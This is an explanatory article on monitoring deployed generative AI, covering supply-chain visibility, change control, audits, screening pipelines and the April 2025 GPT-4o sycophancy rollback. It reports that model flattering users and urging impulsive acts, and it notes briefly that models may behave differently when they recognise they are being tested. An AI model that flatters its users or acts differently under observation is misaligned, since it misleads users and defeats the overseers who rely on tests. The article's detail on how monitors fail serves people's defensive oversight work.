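# Post-deployment monitoring and peer review of generative AI applications

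## What post-deployment monitoring and peer review are

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after an organisation has put it into at least partial operation. In AI safety, peer review is the examination of one organisation's systems or safety evidence by qualified people from another organisation that does the same kind of work. It has little to do with the refereeing of journal articles. Both practices aim to find unsafe behaviour that pre-release tests missed. Both apply to generative AI applications, which are products or services built around a model that produces text, images, code or actions. An application also includes the model's instructions, data sources, tools and filters.

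A furniture retailer that wants a customer-service assistant on its website will rarely train its own model. It pays for access to a model that another firm, the developer, has trained, and it may reach that model through a third firm, a cloud host. The retailer is the deployer. It writes the assistant's standing instructions, connects it to the order records and the returns policy, and adds filters for abusive language. The customer who types a question is the user. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use a similar chatbot as an example and point out that each organisation in the chain can generally see and control only the parts it manages, so typically nobody sees the whole system.

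### Who sees what

The retailer has the best view of daily use. It can read the transcripts and complaints, and it knows its own returns policy well enough to spot a false promise. It can see little or nothing of the model's internals, and it may not know what the developer changed in the latest version.

The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but how much it can see of the retailer's customers' use depends on contracts and on where the model runs. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting misuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. OpenAI's customers can have that content left out if OpenAI approves, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. If the retailer uses a model through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, the standard arrangement gives the developer no access to prompts or answers.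 Certain Bedrock models now require a different setting, under which AWS may retain customers' data and share it with the developer. A retailer can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own machines. The developer then cannot see how the model is used or withdraw it from the retailer.

In August 2026, developers openly disagreed about how much they need to see, because some misuse shows only across several conversations. OpenAI's example, reported by Axios in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), was a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic, a rival developer, had decided to keep business customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, a step it expected to be unpopular. OpenAI proposed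 automated processing that would send it a narrow safety signal while the text stayed on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic has since moved some way in the same direction. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many firms, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that required data retention, so Anthropic is introducing an option, in phases from autumn 2026, to keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. These are the companies' own accounts of their systems. Even with a complete log, a developer could not check facts outside it, such as whether the retailer really takes back a sofa after sixty days.

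The user sees one conversation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties in AI supply chains, notes that users often see little of what happens upstream, though large business customers can pressure model providers. An outside reviewer can question the assistant through the public chat window, as any customer can, but depends on the companies to hand over anything more. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and those who request evidence from them, including documentation, expertise, computing power and the logs of deployed systems. The logs are the main source of information on how a system behaves in practice, and parties to recent lawsuits have fought over whether companies must keep them.

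Regulations and standards typically make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system mainly responsible for monitoring it, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Outsiders also contribute through public databases, which collect incidents from media reports and public disclosures, including some that a provider's own monitoring may miss.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort the relevant information by its content. Hosts usually know which firms and sectors use a model and how heavily. The firms that run applications know what people do with them. Information about harm comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic statistics. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should help to connect these sources, and the retailer's case shows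 why. Forty complaints about invented refund terms suggest a much higher error rate after a thousand conversations than after a million, and only a host or developer could discover that thirty other shops use the same model. Data on where models are in use are currently limited, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as often pieced together from voluntary reports, surveys and public registries.

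### Why tests before release are not enough

Suppose the retailer puts 200 questions to its assistant before launch and finds no fault. A generative model usually picks each word partly by chance, so it can answer a question correctly in testing and still get the same question wrong later. If the assistant invents a refund term in one conversation out of 2,000, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in 200 independent test conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/2000)^200, or about 10 per cent. With 10,000 live conversations a week, the same fault will occur about five times a week. These figures are invented, but any run of 200 independent tests without a fault is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 1.5 per cent.

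That calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, and they often do not. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that developers and deployers run most tests before release in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. Some customers write in fragments, upload photographs of broken chair legs or lose their temper, and some are children. Rao and colleagues cite problems that arose after release, including the case of an airline that was held responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot.

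Then the application changes. The developer issues a new version of the model, the retailer rewrites its returns policy, and a software supplier adds a feature the retailer did not request. The earlier test results are now for a different version of the application. They may also have been unreliable to begin with, because some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

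An application can also fail because of how its parts work together, even if each part passes its own test. Neumann and Singh give the hypothetical example of a support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that she feels overwhelmed, and a database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate classifier then labels the case a mental health crisis, the chatbot responds as if to a crisis, and a formal report is filed. A test of the model alone would find little wrong, because the model responded to the input it received. A test of the whole application might detect the odd result without revealing which combination of parts produced it. Neumann and Singh do not say how often such failures occur.

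Early tests are still needed, because monitoring often finds a fault only after a customer has encountered it, while a test can find it before anyone does. Rao and colleagues treat the two as complements, with findings from live use informing the design of later tests.

### Monitoring, evaluation, audit, review and incident

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement of a deployed system, continuous or not. This includes reading a sample of the assistant's transcripts each week and counting complaints. An evaluation is a planned test in which someone gives a system chosen inputs and scores the outputs, such as the retailer's 200-question test. An evaluation can also be a form of monitoring, for example if the retailer puts the same 200 questions to the live assistant every month.

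An audit checks a system and its records against set criteria and ends in a finding, such as whether an assistant handles customers' addresses as data protection law requires. The term is not always used this way. Neumann and Singh count benchmark tests of a model's abilities as audits. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relation between the two as an open question.

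Unlike these terms, peer review and independent review describe who does the examining. In a peer review, engineers from another retailer with its own assistant could read the test results, go through a set of difficult transcripts and try to provoke failures they have seen in their own system. One model developer's examination of another's safety evidence would also be peer review. A review of the same material by a university group or a public institute that neither builds nor sells such systems would be independent. Peers bring experience of the same work and perhaps a competitor's interests. Independent reviewers don't have that commercial stake, but they may need more help to understand what they see. Both kinds of reviewer may use an evaluation or an audit to reach a judgement.

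An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. For example, it is an incident if the assistant promises a refund, the customer sends back a table because of that promise, and the retailer refuses to pay. If a member of staff corrects the promise before the customer acts, it is a near miss, which only some reporting schemes collect. Laws differ on what counts as an incident, and according to research that Rao and colleagues cite, each public incident database applies its own criteria.

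### What practitioners report: NIST AI 800-4

In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues try to organize this scattered field. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal staff, another had 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees from across the field. At the largest workshop, about 84 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could name several roles. Rao and colleagues acknowledge about 200 outside experts, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, all released by June 2025.

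Nobody recorded the sessions, but the hosts took notes. Two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme, along with excerpts from the papers. This kind of work can show which problems practitioners report and what they say is missing. It cannot show how common those problems are among all deployers, because the attendees were not a random sample. It also cannot show how well any monitoring method works, because the team did not test any on a system with known faults.

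The study distinguishes six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each one to the retailer.

| Category | Question in the NIST study | Example for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do its answers still match the current returns policy? |
| Operational | Does service stay consistent across the infrastructure? | How often does the chat window fail on a busy Saturday? |
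| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do customers realise that they are talking to a machine? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a user extract another customer's address? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant rules? | Does it keep personal data longer than the law allows? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers regularly get worse help? |

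Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the paper excerpts, while security made up a larger share of the excerpts. Rao and colleagues think the difference in human factors, along with the wide range of problems attendees raised, may be a sign that researchers have neglected how people and deployed systems affect each other. One practical human-factors problem is that most customers ignore pop-up surveys, and those who reply tend to be unhappy.

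Other obstacles affect all six categories, and the study sorts them into five groups. It calls some of them gaps (neglected areas) and others barriers (known difficulties), a distinction that Rao and colleagues describe as ambiguous. For example, the study lists detecting deceptive behaviour as a barrier, while *New Report*, the NIST announcement that accompanied it, lists it as a gap.

The first group concerns trusted methods and tools. Attendees said they lacked standards to monitor against, and that it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. Common tools are hard to build because measures that suit one use may be useless for another. Reading logs can also intrude on users' privacy.

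Another group of attendees' complaints concerned visibility and transparency, and these match how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. Deployers could not see what outside suppliers' applications did with their data. Some attendees did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Employers also cannot monitor AI services that staff use through personal accounts.

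In the group on pace of change, attendees described suppliers releasing new features faster than a deployer can check them against its own policies, and human reviewers falling behind as the number of users grows. The group on incentives and organisational culture includes customers who may not pay extra for monitoring, companies that gain little from reporting their own incidents, and field studies with human subjects that can wait months for internal approval, even when they qualify for an exemption from full ethical review. The last group, resources, covers computing costs, the cost of human reviewers and a shortage of qualified staff.

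Attendees also asked who ought to do the monitoring, and who can act once somebody has found a fault. For the furniture retailer, the answer depends on the fault. It can correct a wrong delivery date in its own database the same afternoon. If the model tends to invent refund terms, the retailer can add an instruction or a filter. But unless the retailer holds the model's weights, only the developer can retrain it, and the developer may never have seen the conversation.

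## Controls from model choice to withdrawal

The furniture retailer's choice of model determines much of what it can correct later. If it uses a model through a developer's service, the developer can change or withdraw that model on its own schedule. An open-weight model stays the same, but the retailer must run, filter and monitor it without the developer's help. To trace faults after launch, the retailer therefore needs checks and records from the start.

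The table below follows the assistant through its life. It is an illustration for a mid-sized firm, not a published standard.

| Stage | Check, and who makes it | Record | What an investigator can learn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | A buyer and an engineer try several models on real customer questions and read the suppliers' terms | Models and versions tried, scores, reasons for the choice | Whether the firm knew of a weakness when it chose the model |
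| Adaptation | A returns specialist reads the standing instructions and sample answers | Every version of the instructions, with date and author | Which wording was in force when a bad answer appeared |
| Integration with data and tools | A security engineer tests which records the assistant can read and which actions it can take | Permissions, connected documents and their versions | Whether a wrong answer began in the model or in an outdated document |
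| Release review | A manager from outside the project weighs the test results and any objections | The decision, known faults, objections and the replies to them | Whether anyone gave a warning, and who overruled it |
| Staged release | An engineer compares a small group on the new version with everyone else | Which version each customer got, and when | How many customers a fault could have reached |
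| Operation | Service staff read complaints and a sample of transcripts | Transcripts with version numbers, complaints, corrections | When the fault began, and whether staff had already seen it |
| Model update | The engineer and the returns specialist repeat the tests on the old and new versions | Both sets of results and the decision | Whether the update introduced the fault |
| Withdrawal | A service manager looks for unkept promises and for other software that still depends on the assistant | Shutdown date, reason, open cases, stored logs | What the assistant had promised to customers who make a claim after the shutdown |

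These records are useful only if an investigator can connect them. For example, a customer might complain in July that the assistant promised free collection of a wardrobe. The transcript shows the time, the model version, version 14 of the instructions and the returns policy of 2 May. If the May policy offers free collection, somebody forgot to replace it. If no document mentions free collection, the model probably invented the offer, and the investigator can check the test results for that model version. Without these version details in the transcript, she would have to guess which model, instructions and policy the assistant had used.

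### The Presidio AI Framework

The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* covers a similar life cycle but starts from the model rather than the shop. The Forum wrote this briefing paper with IBM Consulting and published it in January 2024, having already issued recommendations on generative AI in 2023.

The framework has four main actors. An AI model creator designs, trains and releases a model, like the developer in the retailer's case. An AI model adapter, such as the retailer, tailors the model to a particular task. An AI model user works with the model through the creator's own interface, while an AI application user, such as one of the retailer's customers, uses it through somebody else's product. The Forum also includes validators, who test a model from inside the creator's or adapter's organisation, and external auditors, who certify it.

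The life cycle begins with data management, where the creator selects and processes training data. In the building phase, the creator designs, trains and validates the model and approves it internally. In the release phase, the creator decides how much access others get, from fully closed to fully open. An adapter then tailors the model to a particular use and integrates it into an application, while model users access the model directly through the creator's interface.

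For three of these phases the Forum picks out two safeguards each, which it calls guardrails:

- **Building:** red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training.
- **Release:** documentation of the model's data, design and limits, and restrictions on its use.
- **Adaptation:** monitoring for drift, and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let software recognise AI-generated content.

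The Forum's main advice is to "shift left", a software engineering term for testing earlier in development. Creators should build in safeguards during training instead of waiting for release, and should add more at release instead of leaving them to adapters. Adapters should act before they integrate the model into an application. In one of the paper's examples, a person demands the deletion of personal data from a model, as people can in some countries. The creator may then have to retrain the model at great cost, and an adapter will struggle to filter the information out of every answer. Excluding the data before training would have saved both of them this work.

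The advice works when the cause of a fault is already present and somebody knows to look for it. It cannot help with faults caused by later changes, such as a rewritten returns policy, or with tricks that customers have yet to invent. The Forum partly concedes this. It warns that red teaming may miss unknown risks, especially before mass release, and recommends placing safeguards where they are most effective, considering cost and the model's creativity. The paper does not cover the use of specific applications. Its framework draws on interviews, workshops and research, and the Forum reports no trial of whether earlier safeguards prevent more harm than later ones.

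### Version fixing, staged release and rollback

Change control is how an organisation approves, records and, if necessary, reverses changes to a live system. The simplest control is to fix the model version. Developers may offer a model both under a general name, which they can move to another version, and under a dated name, which stays with one version. In a 2023 explanation quoted in the OpenAI developer forum post *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI wrote that most metrics improve with a new version but some tasks may get worse, so customers can request gpt-4-0314 instead of gpt-4.

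Fixing the version prevents changes to the model, but the retailer's documents will keep changing, and the settings around the model may change too. On 10 January 2026, without changing the model's name, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking under two of ChatGPT's settings, and mistakenly also shortened it under a setting that users had chosen for longer thinking. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company restored that setting on 4 February.

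When the retailer wants to change something, it can give the new version to one per cent of customers, chosen at random, while the rest keep the old one. Both groups use the assistant on the same days, so a sale or a delivery strike affects them equally. If nothing goes wrong, the share rises to ten per cent, then to half, then to everyone. Starting with a small share limits harm but can easily miss rare faults. One per cent of 10,000 weekly conversations is 100, and a fault that occurs once in 2,000 conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in them. Some faults also take time to surface, because a customer who relied on a false promise may not send the sofa back for a month.

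The team should write down its conditions for stopping before the first customer gets the new version, because people who have worked on an update for weeks tend to explain away bad results. For the retailer, one disclosure of another customer's address could end the release at once. Invented refund terms could also end it if staff find more of them than under the old version. Someone must have the authority to stop the release without anyone else's approval, even on weekends.

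Rollback means returning all users to the earlier version, which is possible only if that version still exists with its instructions, documents, filters and model. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. The release note includes no figures. A rollback repairs only the software, so a retailer would still have to deal with the customers who received false promises in the meantime.

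### When the supplier changes the model

A fixed model version lasts until the developer retires it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and may shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. A model that a customer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the customer's own examples, stops working when OpenAI retires its base model.

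Many software projects move off a retired model only after its shutdown date. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the public code site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals. An estimated 82 per cent of the moves came after the shutdown date. The checkers classed 40 per cent of the genuine late moves as repairs to live software and 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82 per cent figure is not the share of applications that broke. Kim could not see projects that never moved or whose notes did not name the old model, and a retailer with paying customers may be more careful than a typical open-source project.

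Longer notice was associated with earlier moves. Three Anthropic models had 60 to 76 days' notice, and 86 to 97 per cent of moves away from them came late. OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, had a year's notice, and about 14 per cent of moves away from it came late. Kim points out that leaving the API meant rewriting code, not just changing a model name, which may itself have encouraged people to plan.

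About 8 per cent of the genuine migrations involved a silent failure, where the software did not show users the error. One dog-breed identification application returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The retailer's chat window might apologise to every customer, and staff might mistake the apology for an ordinary answer.

Changing the model's name in the code gets the assistant running again, but its answers may differ. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score in difficult mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but performance on 6 per cent of the problems was reliably worse.

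Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A customer might never notice such differences, but software that reads an order number from a fixed place in the answer could fail because of them. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had mixed results, so their percentages do not apply to a furniture shop's easier questions. Their finding still gives the retailer a reason to test its own cases instead of relying on the developer's published averages.

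*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of important test cases, including past failures, whenever the team changes the supplier, model version, prompt templates or method of ranking retrieved documents, or makes a major update to the documents themselves. The tests look for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and greater bias, and ignore mere differences in wording. The team then accepts the change or rolls it back. *AI Assurance* (2026) adds that one customer question may pass through several prompts, for example to check safety, classify the request, write the answer and format it. A new model may respond differently to any of these prompts, so each needs its own test.

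The company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model for the first time, and *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that a fixed routine cut this to a couple of weeks. Staff run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until everything passes. They then test the current workload, and if that fails, they add to the set of tests and start again. If a preview model is withdrawn with two weeks' notice, even the faster routine would leave no spare time.

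Retiring a model also makes old incidents harder to investigate. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI plans to shut off several older models, including versions of GPT-4, o1 and o3-mini, for customers who use them through its programming interface. An investigator who wants to rerun a disputed question on one of them will then need dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers only in some cases. Kim notes that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but that helps an outside investigator only if Anthropic grants access. The retailer should therefore rerun the cases still in dispute before a shutdown and store the answers.

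### Review by people who did not build the system

The people who built the assistant know it best, but they also want to launch it. Someone from the retailer's complaints department might be a useful reviewer, because she knows which misunderstandings cost money and has no stake in the launch date. She needs the failed test cases as well as the summary, and enough time to try the assistant herself. She also needs the power to delay the release, because otherwise the project manager could launch despite her objections.

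Larger organisations can add an internal audit function, a department that checks whether the organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers of the most capable models could set one up. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, but much of the design would also work for ordinary faults.

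Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. A model audit examines, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model behaves. A system audit checks whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in live operation. A governance audit looks at who can approve a release and how objections reach the board. Findings about a model cost the most to produce and go out of date quickly. Governance findings cost less and last longer, but they can fail to reflect how the technology actually works. They cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers used.

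The proposal favours a chief audit executive inside the company who can call in outside specialists. Employees can examine sensitive material without taking it off the premises, though outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An engineer who moves into audit should wait before examining controls that she helped to design. With only policies and procedures, auditors can judge how a control is supposed to work but not whether staff follow it, so they also need interviews, incident records and walkthroughs.

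Audits normally happen once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Internal audit therefore cannot replace the review of a particular release. It is better suited to finding out whether managers regularly dismiss the same kind of warning across many releases. The proposal relies on audit standards and on experience in other industries, and nobody has yet shown that it works at an AI developer.

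### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which about 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several checks that OpenAI had run on the update. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares the results with those of the old version, people seemed to like the update. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although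 OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Expert testers also tried the model before launch, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the good signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. A release record with each objection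 in its author's own words would show how clear the warning was.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The company's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them. The World Economic Forum lists training on human feedback among its early safeguards but warns that it can introduce new biases, and a form of it probably helped cause the sycophancy in this case.

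Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

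Afterwards OpenAI said that it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to let users opt in to early trials in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The change in who can block a launch, and on what evidence, is the most important because the people who made the launch decision in April already knew about the testers' doubts.

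The rollback did not fully remove the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was among those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

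## Screening live use for unsafe behaviour

Users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days because it affected so many conversations. They would be far less likely to notice if an assistant revealed another customer's address once in 10,000 conversations. Someone has to search the records of live use to find a fault like that. A large service produces more conversations than people can read, so software selects which ones they read.

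### What the log should contain

Besides each transcript's version details, the furniture retailer's log should contain the passages the assistant retrieved from the product database. For example, the assistant might tell a parent that a tall bookcase doesn't need to be fixed to the wall. If the retrieved passages describe a low sideboard, the model repeated a correct sentence about the wrong piece of furniture, and the retailer needs to repair its search function.

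The log should also include every tool call and its result. A tool call is a request from the assistant to other software, for example to look up an order or pay a refund. The retailer needs these records because an assistant can write a polite message while refunding the wrong order. It should also keep the answers that a filter blocked before the customer saw them. Otherwise it will underestimate how often the assistant produces such answers.

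These records are often in different places. The chat window's supplier may have the conversation, the cloud host may have the filter's verdict, and the retailer's order system may have the record of the refund. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the difficulties of monitoring. If every system attaches the same conversation number to its records, staff can link them. The combined log will contain names, addresses and whatever else customers volunteer, so the retailer should limit who can open it and set a date for deleting it.

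### Fast screening and a slower grader

The fast screen checks every conversation, so it has to use little computing power. Some checks, such as hash-matching, detect only known material. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known child sexual abuse images, so it cannot recognise new ones. Classifiers can also detect new material because they learn from examples. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a Claude model that looks for a particular type of harm. OpenAI's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, according to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

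Checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method, the activation probe, which Google now uses in its Gemini models. An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the numbers a model already computes internally while processing a message, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. The retailer could build one only if it ran an open-weight model itself, because it needs access to the model's internals.

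The probe gives each request a score. Requests with a low score pass, those with a high score raise an alarm, and only those in between go to a larger model. Kramár and colleagues tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from ordinary questions about computer security. When the larger model examined about 8 per cent of requests, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or the larger model alone, although the margins of error were wide. In a separate comparison, a combination of the two outperformed the larger model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

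Another option is to send every alarm from the fast screen to a slower grader that can check the whole conversation, the retrieved documents and the retailer's rules. The grader can discard false alarms, but it never receives the conversations that the fast screen let through. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes the same limit when a language model checks the findings of software that scans websites for security holes. The model's performance depends heavily on how the findings are grouped and how the evidence is presented. The retailer might therefore give its grader one suspicious reply with the document behind it, rather than a week's alarms at once.

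### Why most alarms are false

The retailer handles about 1,000,000 conversations in two years. If 100 of them are unsafe, a fast screen that catches 95 per cent of unsafe conversations will flag 95. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the 999,900 safe ones, it will add about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will then be real, even though it classifies 99.5 per cent of all conversations correctly.

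In general, let π be the share of conversations that are unsafe, s the share of unsafe conversations that the screen flags, and f the share of safe conversations that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of alarms that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Now add a slower grader that keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones. With s₁ and f₁ for the fast screen and s₂ and f₂ for the grader, the formula becomes:

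share of remaining alarms that are real = πs₁s₂ / (πs₁s₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂)

| Conversations | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the fast screen | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Kept by the grader, if the stages err independently | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| Kept by the grader, if it repeats 40% of the screen's false alarms | about 86 | about 2,000 | 4% |

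A developer with a million conversations a day, 100 of them unsafe, would need about 255 hours of staff time daily to read the fast screen's alarms at three minutes each. Adding an independent grader would cut that to about nine hours. But the grader would also discard nine or ten of the unsafe conversations the screen caught, so the pipeline would miss 14 or 15 instead of five.

The formula for two stages assumes that their errors are independent within the safe conversations and within the unsafe ones. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers AI tools for authorised attempts to break into computer systems, uses the same formula and warns that this assumption often fails. Stages that use models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts.

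For example, a customer writes that his flat-pack wardrobe is killing him. The fast screen flags the joke as a threat to life, and a grader built on a similar model may well make the same mistake. The grader's 2 per cent error rate might come from a test on ordinary conversations, while the screen's false alarms are mostly jokes and other difficult cases. The last row of the table shows the result if the grader is wrong about 40 per cent of these false alarms. The retailer can measure the grader's error rate on a sample of the screen's alarms instead of assuming it.

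*Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, for example by using another provider's model, another kind of evidence or a fixed rule. If the alarm concerns a refund, a simple rule can compare the promised amount with the price on the order, and jokes in the conversation won't affect the result.

The rarity of the harm matters as much as the quality of the screen. *Agentic Security* gives an example in which 5 per cent of cases are unsafe. The first stage catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others, so it is a much worse screen than the retailer's. Yet 14 per cent of its alarms are correct, and a second stage raises that to 57 per cent. A supplier's claim that most of its product's alarms are correct therefore means little unless the buyer knows how common unsafe cases were in the test.

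### Human triage and action

A person reviewing an alarm needs more than the flagged sentence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems may not capture intent. Reviewers can dismiss an alarm, pass it on for closer review or decide that it justifies a ban. If conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

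The retailer's reviewer should take the alarms in order of possible harm, so a leaked address comes before a rude reply. After dismissing fifty jokes about wardrobes, a reviewer may dismiss the next message without reading it properly. A supervisor can check for this by occasionally mixing known unsafe conversations into the queue. How to balance automated and human-validated monitoring is still an open question in the NIST study.

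A company can act on a single output, an account or a whole application. The retailer can hold back one answer and bring in a member of staff, restrict a customer who keeps trying to obtain other people's addresses, or switch off the refund tool for everyone. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access, account closures and blocks on sharing content. OpenAI can also stop the distribution of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the builder can then remove the problematic content or appeal.

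An alarm from the fast screen alone is weak grounds for a severe step. If the retailer closed accounts on that basis, it would shut out thousands of harmless customers to stop fewer than a hundred harmful conversations. Asking a customer to wait for staff does much less damage when the alarm is false. Once a reviewer confirms an alarm, the retailer has to find the cause and decide whom to inform.

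Appeals give only limited information about wrongful bans. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of the number of appeals. This is not the error rate of the bans, because some people banned by mistake will not appeal, and Anthropic itself decides the appeals. The number of bans more than doubled from 690,000 in the previous six months. More users, more misuse or better detection may explain the increase, but the totals do not show which.

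### Complaints and staff reports

Complaints reach the retailer without passing through the screen, so they can reveal faults it misses. But customers complain only about what they notice and dislike. A customer who is falsely promised a refund has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive, and someone who uses the assistant to write fraudulent messages will never complain about its help.

Customers who do complain may also misjudge the problem. OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one the user reported, and sometimes find none. The retailer should therefore keep the customer's own description next to the reviewer's decision. If it keeps only the category the customer chose from a menu, a leaked address may be filed under "delivery problem".

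A complaint is of little use if nobody handles it. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers through the company's form for users in the European Union. CCDH received one reply within two weeks, according to its report *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read some of the others without replying, but users can't tell whether it did.

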